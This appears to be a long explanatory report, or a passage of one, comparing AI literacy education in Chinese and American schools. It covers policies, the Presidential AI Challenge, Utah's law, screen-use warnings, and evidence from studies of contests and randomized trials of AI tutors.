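The ministry published its AI literacy framework for schoolchildren on 30 November. It has 12 indicators in four areas: values, knowledge, skills and thinking. Its central idea is that people should remain in charge when they work with AI, according to China Education News Network's *Ministry of Education Issues AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary Students* (2026). Local authorities must include AI literacy in their assessments of schools and students and monitor it regularly. The ministry encourages them to assess students on realistic tasks, such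 as analyzing a case or working on a problem with an AI tool.

The Reuters finding is already partly out of date. China now has a common list of what to assess, but it doesn't yet have a common test or national results. Two provinces could use the same 12 indicators, set tasks of very different difficulty, and report the same share of "AI-literate" pupils.

The framework may also fit poorly with the plans in Ningxia and Gansu. Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026) reported that a ministry official warned against turning the framework into new exam-oriented criteria that would add to students' workload. If a school entrance exam includes AI literacy, schools will almost certainly prepare students for it despite this warning.

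### What happens in classrooms

The two schools that Chen and Ning describe in most detail are very different. One of them, Beijing New Talent Academy, is a private boarding school that charges $39,000 a year. It has more than 2,000 students and its own curriculum in AI, robotics and programming. A 13-year-old student there has built more than 200 apps with AI and pitches ideas to investors.

Funan County Qinqing High School, in rural Anhui province, has 4,000 pupils, most of them children of migrant workers, and too few qualified teachers. The pupils study core subjects on tablets through AI-generated lessons, and when they get stuck, the software asks them questions instead of giving the answer. The headmaster credits this approach with helping to raise university admissions from below 60 percent to 90 percent, but Reuters could not verify the figures. Even if the figures are right, they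 are evidence about using AI to learn other subjects, not about AI literacy.

Much of the evidence for China's lead has the same limitation, because it describes schools using AI, perhaps very well, rather than teaching students about it. Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026) opens with a mathematics class in Beijing. Software had analyzed weeks of the students' homework and quiz results and prepared questions at different levels for the class. At another Beijing school, software makes a first assessment of students' programming work, so the teacher no longer has to check every line.

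China does have such lessons. *China strives to cultivate tech-savvy generation in AI-driven classrooms* (Xinhua, 2025) describes a junior high school in Shenzhen where students learned how a neural network recognizes handwritten digits from features such as the strokes in a "7", and a 14-year-old adjusted the network's settings. This lesson is similar to the winning insect lesson, but more technical and for students about twice as old. Michigan Public (2026), an American public radio network, reported on an AI course that starts with the basics in third grade, moves on to data and coding in fourth, and reaches algorithms and "intelligent agents" in fifth. These examples can't show how common such lessons are, because reporters tend to visit schools that are worth writing about.

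Ted Mo Chen, chief of staff at the Chinese education technology company ClassIn, told Reuters that "implementation is all over the place" and that few of the schools he had visited had integrated AI into the curriculum effectively. His company sells to schools, so he might have an interest in finding that they need help, but the reporters also found very different approaches across the country.

China's spending on teaching children about AI is hard to estimate. In the procurement records, Chen and Ning found commitments of at least $31 million over the previous year for AI classroom equipment, training and teaching platforms, or about 16 cents for each of China's nearly 200 million schoolchildren. The true total is probably much larger, because thousands of local governments buy their own equipment and nobody publishes a national figure. A consultancy, iResearch, put China's spending on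 digital education in 2025 at just under $83 billion, but this covers far more than AI lessons.

Some Chinese plans use AI to monitor students. Guizhou province is introducing facial recognition and behavioral analysis in classrooms, and Yunnan plans to use AI to record and analyze lessons in 14,000 classrooms. A count of classrooms with AI would include all of these, but students don't learn about AI from being recorded unless a teacher explains how the system works and what it gets wrong.

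### AI lessons in American schools

The best American figures come from an EdWeek Research Center survey of 499 teachers, principals and district leaders in December 2025 and January 2026. Langreo and Prothero reported that nearly eight in ten respondents said high school students in their district were receiving lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. For grades 6 to 8, the figure was 73 percent.

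These numbers are high for a country with no national requirement, and they make it hard to argue that American schools have ignored the subject. The sample was nationally representative and large enough that chance alone would rarely move the results by more than about four percentage points. But the figure of nearly 80 percent is the share of educators who answered yes, not the share of high school students who were learning about AI. In a district where 25 of 1,000 high school students take an elective course on AI, every educator could truthfully answer yes, although only 2.5 percent of the students are getting the lessons.

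The published figures also don't show how long the lessons were or what they covered. Both a single assembly about not cheating with chatbots and a semester of machine learning might count. The American survey can't be compared directly with a Chinese city's rule, because it suggests that many schools give lessons but not how many lessons they give. The rule requires a set number of lessons, but it doesn't show whether schools give them.

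The United States relies on decentralized, nonbinding guidance and lacks dedicated funding or state-level standards for teachers, according to Stanford's AI Index, as described in the Reuters investigation. More than half the states had AI guidelines for their districts by the time of Trump's order, but guidelines on using AI may not lead to lessons about it.

The closest American equivalent of Shanghai's rule would be a state mandate, but state laws can require much less. A 2024 California law requires a state commission to *consider* including AI literacy when it next revises the curriculum frameworks for mathematics, science and history. Ohio required school districts to adopt a policy on AI by July 2026. That requirement is binding, but a district can meet it with rules about when students may use a chatbot, without teaching them how one works.

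In a Pew Research Center survey in the fall of 2025, about two thirds of American teenagers said they used chatbots, and roughly three in ten said they did so every day. Such wide use is a reason to teach AI literacy, but it doesn't show that students already have it.

### How the parts of the claim hold up

The claim that the Presidential AI Challenge was a response to China is plausible but unproven. The timing fits, since the Chinese ministry's notice came first, and one cabinet secretary described the contest as preparation for a race with China. But neither Trump in his order nor the first lady in her speech at the ceremony mentioned China, and "direct response" is too strong without evidence from a document or an official who took part in the decision.

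Shpitz accurately describes AI as an official part of the curriculum in Chinese schools, but it is not a separate national subject like mathematics. Most of the national policy is about fitting AI into other courses, although readers could easily take Shpitz's wording to mean a weekly AI class with its own teacher and textbook.

Shpitz is correct that AI lessons are compulsory in large Chinese cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, but didn't mention how few lessons Beijing requires or how new the rule was. Beijing's lessons became compulsory in September 2025, days after Melania Trump launched the contest, so the city had not quite completed its first school year under the rule when the article appeared. Guangzhou started citywide AI lessons earlier, in 2022, according to Liang (2026), *From primary to high schools, students showcase AI-powered projects*.

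The claim that AI is "deeply embedded" is fair for some Chinese schools but premature for the country as a whole. Fewer than half the provinces had binding plans, delivery was uneven, and the government's own target for nearly universal AI education is 2030. The claim is more convincing for AI as a teaching and monitoring tool than for AI as something pupils understand.

American schools are behind Chinese schools in the AI teaching that governments require, but it isn't known whether American students are behind. The contest can do little about it either way.

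American companies can have the best AI models while Chinese schools have the better AI lessons, so the administration could be right about keeping a lead and Shpitz could be right about catching up. Better lessons would not necessarily produce a technological lead soon, since a Beijing second grader who started AI lessons in 2025 will not finish university until about 2040.

### Can anyone rank the two countries?

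The best argument for China's approach is that a minimum number of hours reaches children who wouldn't seek out AI lessons themselves, including those who are bored or busy and those whose parents have never heard of machine learning. China also has the other things that support a school subject: a sequence of topics by age, plans to train and examine teachers, national online materials, and now a list of things to assess. If only one in ten Chinese schoolchildren got a decent AI lesson this year, that would be about 20 million children, or 1,000 times the number who took part in the American contest.

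China's state media go much further. Xinhua's *China pioneers AI-driven education as world seeks new schooling models* (2026) placed the country "miles ahead of most peers". Its evidence includes university laboratories built with Huawei and a teaching assistant product from iFlytek, which the company says saves teachers four to seven hours a week. That figure comes from the company's own trial, so it is weak evidence of time saved, and it has no bearing on whether children understand AI.

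Nobody has given comparable groups of Chinese and American students the same test of AI knowledge, so there is no sound basis for ranking them. The Chinese evidence consists mainly of plans and the American evidence mainly of educators' impressions, and either could be badly misleading. If Beijing's schools gave all eight lessons but spent them on chatbot demonstrations, while a typical American district gave only three but had pupils train a classifier and study its errors, the American pupils might well understand AI better. The opposite is just as possible, and neither the Chinese rules nor the American survey would show which was true. The Chinese research on AI use and exam scores doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns how using AI affects results in other subjects, not how well students understand AI.

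The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) plans to assess media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international study of 15-year-olds, which may give the United States and China a common test. The test would help compare the two countries only if both took part on comparable terms. In 2018, four of China's richer provinces and cities represented the country. They included Beijing and Shanghai, which also have some of the most developed AI lessons. Results from these four places would be a poor guide to AI literacy in rural Anhui.

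China clearly leads in policy, and probably also in the share of pupils guaranteed some teaching about AI, at least in the cities that set minimum hours. There is not enough evidence to tell whether Chinese children know more about AI, so that claim remains a guess. A fairly modest study could help test it by giving a few thousand randomly chosen students in each country the same practical task, such as finding out why an image classifier fails, and scoring the answers without knowing which country they came from.

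### A contest is not a curriculum

Beijing requires a minimum of about six hours of AI lessons per pupil each year. A contest team that meets for two hours a week over ten weeks spends 20 hours on its project, more than three years' worth of that minimum. But even if all 20,000 American participants had spent 20 hours each, which is a generous assumption, the total would average only about 27 seconds per schoolchild in the country.

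The contest and the curriculum also reach different children. A contest attracts volunteers, many of whom already have an interested teacher or parent, and it rewards the best of them. A curriculum has to work for a child who doesn't care about AI and a teacher who has just learned the material. Making the contest ten times larger wouldn't change this, although a good contest can give teachers ideas that they later use with whole classes, and the insect lesson is an obvious candidate.

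Chinese officials treat contests and lessons as complementary. Lu Yu of Beijing Normal University, who is secretary-general of the city's expert committee on AI education, told Liang that China needs programs for top talent as well as AI education for everyone, so that more children can discover an interest in it. The ministry's 2024 notice likewise calls for AI festivals, exhibitions and debates in addition to lessons. By this standard, the Presidential AI Challenge resembles the contest half of China's policy, and states and districts would have to supply the lessons.

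A student showcase in Beijing in June 2026 was close to a Chinese counterpart of the White House event. Seven primary and secondary students from across the country presented AI projects at a forum, and an exhibition displayed more than a dozen others, according to Liang in the state-run *Global Times*. The projects addressed problems much like those in the American contest. A team from Hunan province had built an assistant that teaches visually impaired women to apply makeup, and a Beijing primary school pupil presented a robot that patrols rivers and analyzes the water. In Ningxia, seventh graders developed a system that detects birds approaching goji berry fields and repels them, according to People's Daily Online's *Smart education opens new possibilities for every student in Yinchuan* (2026). Any of these projects could plausibly have entered Track II, which is for built solutions.

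Their quality is harder to compare. Liang didn't report how the organizers chose the seven students, whether anyone scored the projects, or how often the makeup assistant or the river robot made mistakes. The American contest is better documented, with public rules, a scoring guide and a list of winners, but the winners' test results are nearly as hard to find. State newspapers are also unlikely to print a story about a dull AI class or a failed project, and the White House didn't invite the teams that gave up in December.

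One of the Chinese projects has a published account of user testing. Jin Yihong, a primary school pupil from Shanghai, used voice input to make a racing game for people with limited movement, because he still can't type well. A person with cerebral palsy tried the game, said he could "play it all day", and suggested different levels for players with different physical conditions. One favorable user is thin evidence that the game works for disabled players in general, but his suggestion is useful to a designer.

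Jin began thinking about disability after his teacher in an AI course introduced him to someone with a disease that makes it hard to control his limbs. The pupils in Alcoa, Tennessee, who designed Homework Helper had an AI club and a teacher willing to run it. A child with an equally good idea at a school without either might never have heard of the contest.

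## Praise, doubts and the backlash against classroom technology, June to September 2026

Education experts who commented on the June awards liked the contest's format but weren't sure how much the students had learned. Langreo and Prothero quoted two of them. Karim Meghji, president of the nonprofit CodeAI (formerly Code.org), was excited that the contest was "getting students to actually start doing something", because tinkering with the technology is a big part of learning about it. Lisa O'Masta, who runs Learning.com, a digital skills company for students, liked that the contest presented the winners as "builders and problem-solvers, as opposed to users of a tool".

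O'Masta's praise fits some winners better than others, because three of the six student champions won with proposals, and a team could write a good proposal without building anything.

Meghji's main doubt was whether anyone had connected the contest's practical work to "foundational learning." Physics students read a book and then throw rocks in the air, Meghji said, and the contest was the rock-throwing. A student who has only thrown rocks knows that they come down, but can't calculate where the next one will land. Similarly, a team can keep rewriting a chatbot's instructions until its replies look right without learning why it sometimes gives bad advice.

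O'Masta was more worried about the students' subjects. Many were sensitive enough to require an understanding of "privacy, bias, accuracy, human oversight", and she questioned whether the students had fully examined the risks. Her concern is reasonable for a tool that helps police identify hotels or a chatbot that invites children to describe being bullied.

The White House declined to comment on these broader concerns. The best available reply is in the contest's guidebook, which asked students to consider whether their use of AI was appropriate and responsible. This only partly addresses O'Masta's concerns, because the final scoring guide gave builders credit for testing accuracy but not for considering privacy or bias.

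The doubts about privacy and bias therefore remain, and so does Meghji's question about foundations, especially for the proposals, where there was nothing to test. The judges who questioned the finalists may know some of the answers. The organizers could let everyone else check by publishing the winners' written narratives, which the families have already licensed the government to publish.

The two winning entries by teachers are a better answer to Meghji than the student projects are, because Carrie Robledo's second graders studied their insect classifier's errors and the Camden Catholic students had to learn the biology first. To strengthen the foundations, the organizers could start by sending both lessons to every team's supervising adult.

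Meghji and O'Masta both lead organizations that supply the kind of lesson they found missing, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Their conclusion is still fair, because nobody has published a measure of what the contestants learned.

### Senators ask for evidence

On 4 June, five days before the ceremony, three senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs and policy for Congress, to study AI in K-12 schools. They were Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, and two Democrats, Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware and Tim Kaine of Virginia. Their letter, from Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester's office (2026), has three groups of questions:

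- **Learning.** How do AI tools affect critical thinking and achievement, do general chatbots differ from products made for schools, and how do adults supervise their use?
- **Teachers.** What training do teachers get, who provides it, and how much are states and districts spending?
- **Special education.** How do students with disabilities use AI, and who checks when a teacher uses it to draft an *individualized education program*, the legal plan for such a student's support?

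Nearly all of this concerns learning *with* AI. The senators call basic AI literacy essential for teachers, but their closest question to that is who trains teachers in "how AI functions". They don't mention the contest, and even a thorough GAO study of their questions would be little help in judging it.

Langreo and Prothero cited Tuberville's request as a sign that not all Republicans shared the White House's enthusiasm. His remarks at a Senate hearing on 16 June suggest that he was a cautious supporter rather than an opponent. K-12 Dive reported that the "real question" for him was whether students would get help to use AI well. He thought AI could let students learn at their own pace and free teachers to teach, but he worried about student data, weaker critical thinking, and rural schools without access to the technology. In language the first lady might have used, he also wanted students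 to be ready "to compete, innovate and lead", as Power 107's *Educators seek balance between AI innovation, traditional learning* reported.

Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, testified to the senators that more than half of schools had given teachers no training on using AI safely. She asked for "federal leadership, structured support, and dedicated funding", but two months earlier the Education Department had left most safeguards to states and districts.

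Tuberville said at the hearing that GAO planned to begin its study soon. Six months later, in early December, there was no sign of published findings, but GAO's larger studies often take a year or more.

### What Utah restricted

States were moving faster than Congress, but Stateline's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (2026) described them as trying to catch up with students and teachers who were already using AI. Utah's legislature gave final approval to a law on classroom technology on 6 March 2026 (Wallgren, 2026), and it took effect on 1 July.

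The Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) requires the state board of education to write a model policy that every district must base its own on. Under that policy, teachers can't use generative AI to "independently grade" work or to make "high-stakes" decisions, meaning those on placement, discipline, promotion to the next grade, or eligibility for a program. This is narrower than Langreo and Prothero's summary of the law as a ban on using AI for grading and for "essential decisions" about students. But the policy must also encourage teachers to use AI tools for instruction and to reduce their workload.

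People will argue over the word "independently". A teacher might let a chatbot propose grades for 120 essays and approve each one in five seconds. This presumably breaks the law, which also requires teachers to retain their "professional judgment", but a principal would have trouble noticing.

The rules on screens are strictest for the youngest children. From kindergarten to grade 3, the model policy must prohibit classroom screen time except for computer science and for preparing and taking standardized tests. Utah defines screen time, however, as using a device *without* instruction, guidance or interaction from a teacher, so a lesson around a screen doesn't count. Applied to the contest's projects and a few similar cases, the rules would work roughly like this:

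| Use of AI | Under Utah's rules |
|---|---|
| Second graders train an insect classifier with their teacher | Allowed, if the district has approved the website |
| A teacher assigns fifth graders homework that requires an online app such as Homework Helper | Not allowed, because elementary homework can't require the internet |
| A seventh grader has a chatbot draft a class assignment | Allowed only if the teacher has authorized it for a specific purpose |
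| A tenth grader takes an optional hands-on AI course | Allowed, with a parent's written consent |
| A chatbot grades the whole class by itself | Not allowed |

The best teaching project in the contest would therefore have been legal in Utah. The law also requires the state's computer science standards to cover AI and its role in filtering information and making decisions. Although commentators counted it as part of the backlash, the law may well do more for AI literacy in Utah than the contest has, because the standards apply to children who would never enter a contest.

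Utah also now requires schools to tell parents in writing when they use generative AI for lessons, tests or classroom activities, a safeguard that the Education Department had declined to require. The policy must also ban AI tools for "biometric surveillance" and "psychological profiling", which would rule out the facial recognition that China's Guizhou province is bringing into classrooms.

Utah's parent-teacher association, the Utah PTA, supported the law. In *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026), it described the law as "not a safety law or a ban" and expected it to give parents more say, though perhaps at some cost to schools. The legislature provided no money to carry out the law.

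By the fall, staff at the Utah State Board of Education had prepared a first draft of the model policy, dated August, and the law required the board to post a final version before December. Districts had until the end of June 2027 to adopt their own policies. Meanwhile, their approaches to students' use of Google's Gemini chatbot varied, according to KSL's *How Utah students use AI in school depends on where they go*.

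### Warnings about screens and chatbots

The Trump administration itself contributed to the backlash. On 20 May, three weeks before the awards, the health department released a surgeon general's advisory on the harms of screen use (HHS, 2026). A committee led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. issued it because the country had been without a surgeon general since January 2025, according to EdSurge's *Surgeon General Advisory Wants Kids to Live ‘Beyond the Confines of Screens’* (2026).

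The U.S. *Surgeon General's Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* acknowledges that screens can have some benefits. Its main concerns are a growing range of risks to children's health and the features companies build into their products to increase "engagement". It also warns that using chatbots for companionship can harm young people. Jones (2026) noted in *'Get off your phones'* that the warning does not recommend a specific limit on screen time.

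The advisory, a public warning with no legal force, asked schools to ban phones for the whole school day, which many districts were already doing or considering. It didn't stop the contest or any AI lessons, but it gave worried parents an official document to take to school board meetings.

The advisory is compatible with the contest if "screen time" means an evening of videos and a contest project means a class photographing beetles. It is harder to reconcile with Friendzone, a project the White House honored in June that encourages children to tell a chatbot about their feelings. Friendzone is meant to give advice about bullying, not to be a friend, but a lonely child might still come back to it every night. Any team that builds something similar should read a warning about companion chatbots.

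In June, two Republican senators, Ted Cruz of Texas and Josh Hawley of Missouri, were still campaigning for legislation to regulate chatbots and restrict children's access to them, according to Langreo and Prothero. The effect of any such law on the contest would depend on its wording, because a broad restriction could cover a school team's homework helper as well as a company's AI companion.

### The visit to Mountain View Elementary

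On 15 September Melania Trump visited Mountain View Elementary School in Jefferson, a small town in the mountains of northwestern North Carolina, as WSOC TV's *First Lady Melania Trump visits Ashe County elementary school* (2026) reported. She talked with pupils, teachers and staff about how they used technology. (Robledo's school, the home of the winning insect lesson, is in the same state but more than 100 miles away.)

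Her most quoted remark about the children was "I think they need to learn we need to lead." PBS News' *First lady Melania Trump says kids need to learn AI 'to lead'* (2026) shortened it in a way that could suggest she wanted the children to become leaders. The full sentence puts children's need to learn beside the country's need to lead, as the president's April 2025 order had done, and doesn't specify what a child in elementary school should learn.

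She also surprised the pupils with a gift, which set off a debate about AI in the classroom, according to Neira (2026) in *Melania Trump’s unexpected gift to elementary students sparks debate over AI*. The timing already made an argument likely. Binkley (2026) reported in *As AI debate flares, Melania Trump will tour a North Carolina school* that prominent technology leaders were calling for more oversight of AI. The day before the visit, the president had angrily dismissed as a "hoax" the idea that more limits were needed.

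North Carolina also had one of the year's most closely watched Senate races, and the president was due there for a rally the next day. The first lady had planned her trip long before, but people had good reason to see it as campaigning.

### What supporters and objectors were arguing about

The administration's case for AI in schools was partly about jobs. At the task force meeting in September 2025, officials argued that AI would help American workers rather than hurt them, and the first lady presented early AI literacy as a key to the country's success, according to Axios' *Melania on AI in education* (2025). The jobs argument is most convincing for high school students, who may need the skills within a year or two. Robledo's second graders will not finish high school until 2036. By then the software they used in 2026 will be long out of date, though the habit of asking why a machine got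 something wrong might last.

The case for hands-on learning is stronger, and it doesn't depend on enthusiasm for AI. Associated Press' *Utah got out ahead of AI in the classroom* (2026) reported that a growing number of public schools were bringing chatbots into class partly so that students could see their shortcomings. A student who catches a chatbot inventing a quotation from a novel the class has just read will probably remember it better than a teacher's warning. Many students will also use the tools anyway. Blunt Rochester told the June hearing of reports that 84 percent of students used AI in their schoolwork, so a school that avoids the subject may leave them to learn about it on their own.

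Supporters also pointed to children who get little help with schoolwork. In an opinion piece quoted in East Wing Magazine's *Melania Trump Defends Her Stance on AI and Education*, the first lady argued that AI could explain difficult subjects at any hour to students in remote or poor communities. A child whose parents can't help with algebra and whose school has no tutor might reasonably prefer an imperfect explanation to none.

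The first lady was defending herself against Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, one of the country's largest teachers' unions. In March, the first lady had described an imaginary humanoid educator called "Plato". The next day, Weingarten accused her of wanting to replace human teachers with robots. Weingarten said she had "said the quiet part out loud", according to East Wing Magazine's *Teachers’ Union Leader Rebukes Melania Trump’s AI Advocacy*. The first lady replied that teachers would "remain the foundation of education" and that AI was "not intended to replace teachers with humanoids".

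Weingarten's interpretation went further than the speech, in which Plato taught children at home. But the first lady had called Plato an educator, and a teacher could understandably have seen that as a threat. Tuberville, Blunt Rochester and Kaine made the underlying objection more carefully in their letter. They wrote that human teachers can respond to a student's emotions, motivation and social situation in ways that current AI tools can't fully replicate, so the tools work best when they add to teaching rather than replace it.

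Another objection is that children need knowledge to judge what a chatbot tells them. In January the first lady had told students that memorization "unlocked opportunity" in the past and that curiosity would do so now, as Giella recalled in November. But a child who has memorized the multiplication table will catch the mistake if a chatbot claims that 7 × 8 is 54, while a child who is only curious may not. Several commenters on the Education Department's grant policy had made a similar point.

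Many parents complained that their children already spent too much of the school day looking at screens, and that another laptop program, however educational, would add to that time.

Most of these objections apply to using AI as a tutor or to fill time, and much less to a short lesson on how a classifier makes mistakes. The insect project replaces no teacher, needs little screen time, and gives children a reason to go outside and look at beetles. The White House made its position harder to defend by promoting both kinds of AI education together, and by giving an imaginary robot tutor more attention in March than it gave the classifier lesson in June.

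It is hard to tell from the available figures how many parents and teachers were on each side. In their letter to GAO, the senators cited a Pew Research Center survey in which a quarter of American teachers thought AI tools did more harm than good in schools, but Pew had published it in May 2024, and both the tools and their use had changed a lot by 2026. The other survey cited in the letter covered only 303 teachers, in the United States and India combined. Education Week's survey from the winter was newer, but its published results on AI literacy cover whether schools were teaching it, not whether anyone wanted them to. None of these surveys asked American parents at what age, if any, they would like their children to start with AI.

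## What studies show about learning through AI projects and contests

The Presidential AI Challenge is meant to interest students in AI and make them competent in it. These aims need separate evidence, because a student might love building a chatbot without learning why it produces false information, or might learn why and still choose a career in another field.

The results that the White House and ORISE announced in June do not include a test of what the students knew before and after, and it is too early to know what the students will go on to study. The closest available evidence comes from studies of older science contests, which examine interest, and studies of AI in classrooms, which provide only indirect evidence about competence.

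### Science contests and career plans

A large American survey gives some evidence that contests build interest. Miller, Sonnert and Sadler (2017), in *The influence of students' participation in STEM competitions*, analyzed answers from 15,847 university students about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The students were all taking compulsory English courses, so the sample wasn't limited to people who had already chosen science.

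Students who had entered robotics contests, science fairs and similar competitions were more likely to want a STEM career by the end of high school, even after researchers accounted for their earlier interest. The link also depended on the contest's field, which suggests that an AI contest might attract students to computing but not draw many more to chemistry.

The students were looking back from university, however, and those now studying engineering may misremember how keen they were when they were younger. The survey also couldn't include anyone who entered a contest but never went to university.

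Smith, Jaeger and Thomas (2019), in *Science Olympiad Is Why I'm Here*, studied students at one university who had competed in Science Olympiad, an American team competition. They combined university records with a survey and group discussions, and asked how the students thought the contest had influenced them. A student who credits the contest with her choice of degree may be right, but she can't know what she would have chosen without it.

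The Australian Department of Education judges, based partly on the American survey, that contests of this kind improve students' engagement or achievement in STEM. It also warns that some forms of competition can cause anxiety and fear of failure, and advises organizers to emphasize learning over winning. The Presidential AI Challenge is partly in line with this advice, since a team can submit a project for a certificate without competing.

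### Why entrants look better than they should

Students who enter a contest are usually keen already, and they are more likely to have a school that told them about it. Blankenburg, Höfer and colleagues (2016) noted in *The effectiveness of a project day* that most schools don't make science competitions a regular part of their program, so many students don't know the competitions exist. Simply comparing entrants with everyone else therefore mixes the effect of the contest with differences that existed before it, a problem researchers call *selection*.

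These numbers are invented. A district has 1,000 students, of whom 200 are keen on technology. Without a contest, half of the keen students and 5 percent of the others would want a career in AI. A contest raises each student's chance by five percentage points, and 100 students enter, 80 of them from the keen group.

| | Entrants who want an AI career | Others who want an AI career |
|---|---|---|
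| Keen beforehand | 44 of 80 (55%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Not keen beforehand | 2 of 20 (10%) | 39 of 780 (5%) |
| **All students** | **46 of 100 (46%)** | **99 of 900 (11%)** |

The bottom row shows a gap of 35 points, seven times the true effect of five points. Comparing keen entrants with keen students who stayed out would give the correct figure. Miller and colleagues did something similar when they accounted for earlier interest.

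This only works if the researchers have measured everything that matters. Suppose that half of the 200 keen students have a parent who works with computers, and that 60 percent of these would want an AI career anyway, compared with 40 percent of the other keen students. Suppose also that 60 of the 80 keen entrants have such a parent. Even if the contest had no effect, 55 percent of keen entrants would want an AI career, compared with 47 percent of keen students who didn't enter. Researchers who asked students about their interest but not about their parents would wrongly attribute the eight-point difference to the contest.

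The same problem affects studies of software. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) gives an example from Deer Valley, Arizona, where about 6,000 middle schoolers had access to Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and a gain of 0.11 would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 past about four classmates. But students who practice every week may be the sort who improve anyway, and the study couldn't rule that out.

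### Testing whether AI lessons work

The best evidence on competence would come from controlled studies of AI literacy lessons, but good evidence on any use of AI in schools is scarce. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer L O L G O P (2026), reports that a Stanford University review of 800 studies found only 20 with causal results. That count covers AI in schools generally, so it doesn't show how many of the 20, if any, tested lessons about AI itself.

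The reliability of a study of such lessons depends on how it tests what pupils learned. It is easy to ask pupils how well they understand AI, but their answers can mislead. For example, a class of 24 might rate its own understanding at 2.5 out of 5 before a lesson and 4 afterward. If the teacher then gave the pupils an image classifier that mistakes ants for beetles, six might work out that the backgrounds caused the mistake, compared with five before the lesson. The lesson would have raised their confidence but barely improved their understanding. A good lesson on how chatbots fail might also lower pupils' opinion of their own knowledge, even though they had learned from it.

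A control group matters because children also learn about AI from videos, older siblings and the news. A class that took the same test in September and May would probably improve even without AI lessons.

Carrie Robledo's insect lesson would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could find 40 second-grade teachers who want to teach it and randomly assign 20 to teach it in the fall and 20 in the spring. In January, children in all 40 classes would try to explain what was wrong with the same faulty classifier. The people scoring the answers wouldn't know which classes had already had the lesson. Because all the teachers had volunteered, their enthusiasm couldn't explain a difference between the two groups.

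### Three trials of AI tutors

There is much more evidence on learning *other* subjects with AI, and people often cite it in arguments about AI education in general. Three randomized trials reached quite different results: Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) in Sierra Leone, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) in Tennessee, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026) at the University of Maryland.

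| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7–8 | Middle schoolers behind in mathematics, at 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Assigned at random | Classrooms | Grades within each school | Instructors |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Actual use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Typical student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever tried it |
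| Effect | +0.26 SD in mathematics | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in mathematics | −0.37 SD in final grades |

Google DeepMind announced the Sierra Leone result on 9 June, the day of the White House ceremony, in the post *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). The gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, although the plausible range runs from almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations) to nearly half a standard deviation. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and had an outside organization, Oxford MeasurEd, write and run the tests.

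Teachers introduced each topic, had pupils work on it with Gemini in pairs, led a class discussion and summed up. Teachers in the comparison classes had the same training but carried on with ordinary lessons, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from working in pairs and the discussion. Stronger pupils also gained more. Google estimates that a pupil who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below would gain about 0.06 SD.

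The Tennessee trial tested Khanmigo, the Khan Academy tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer. Oreopoulos and Low found a small gain, about what one would expect from Khan Academy's practice exercises without the AI. Nearly every student tried the tutor, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17 percent of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

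This complicates the case for Homework Helper, the winning proposal for a similar tutor. Children who won't ask for help at all may be more common than children who want the answer too quickly, and their reluctance isn't easy to fix. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside each exercise in January 2026, the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

The fall in grades at Maryland is the hardest result to interpret. Bartanen, an education professor, pointed out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that only about 15 percent of the students with access to the assistant ever opened it, and about 40 percent of those who did had only one session. Across all courses, Liu and colleagues estimated a fall of 0.29 SD, which was less certain than their larger estimate for sections of the same course. If the whole fall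 came from students who used the assistant, their grades would have had to drop by about 1.9 SD, and one session with a chatbot can't plausibly cause a drop that would take an average student into the bottom 3 percent.

If the drop is real, something else must explain most of it. Instructors might have changed their teaching once they knew the assistant was there, or the 15 instructors who got it might have been tougher graders by chance. The study was also a weak test of tutoring, because only two instructors ended the semester with the assistant set to guide students toward answers instead of supplying them.

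Another randomized trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), tested AI tools that instructors had designed for their own courses. It found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. Together with the Sierra Leone result, this suggests that access to a tutor matters less than whether a teacher has planned work around it, though the trials differ in too many other ways to prove it.

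All of these researchers measured mathematics scores or performance in university courses, not AI literacy.

### Two Chinese studies of students who use AI

Students who use chatbots without a teacher planning the work seem to do worse. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China for up to 30 months. Within six months of starting to use AI, students' homework scores rose by 18 percent and the time they spent on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent.

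The obvious explanation is that students had the chatbot do their homework. About four fifths of the AI users scored high on their homework and finished it exceptionally quickly. Those who took about as long as everyone else lost little on exams. Exam losses also grew with use, from about 5 percent for students who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30 percent for those who used it five hours or more, according to The Decoder.

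The researchers compared the change in each AI user's scores with the change over the same months among students who never used AI. This addresses the objection that users were weaker students to begin with. But the researchers didn't assign AI to anyone, so other causes could still affect the result. Suppose a boy loses interest in school in March, starts giving his homework to a chatbot in April and does badly in his June exams. The study would attribute his whole decline to AI, even though part of it would have happened anyway. The method also relies on students' own reports of when they started using AI, which their teachers asked them to check against the registration dates in their apps.

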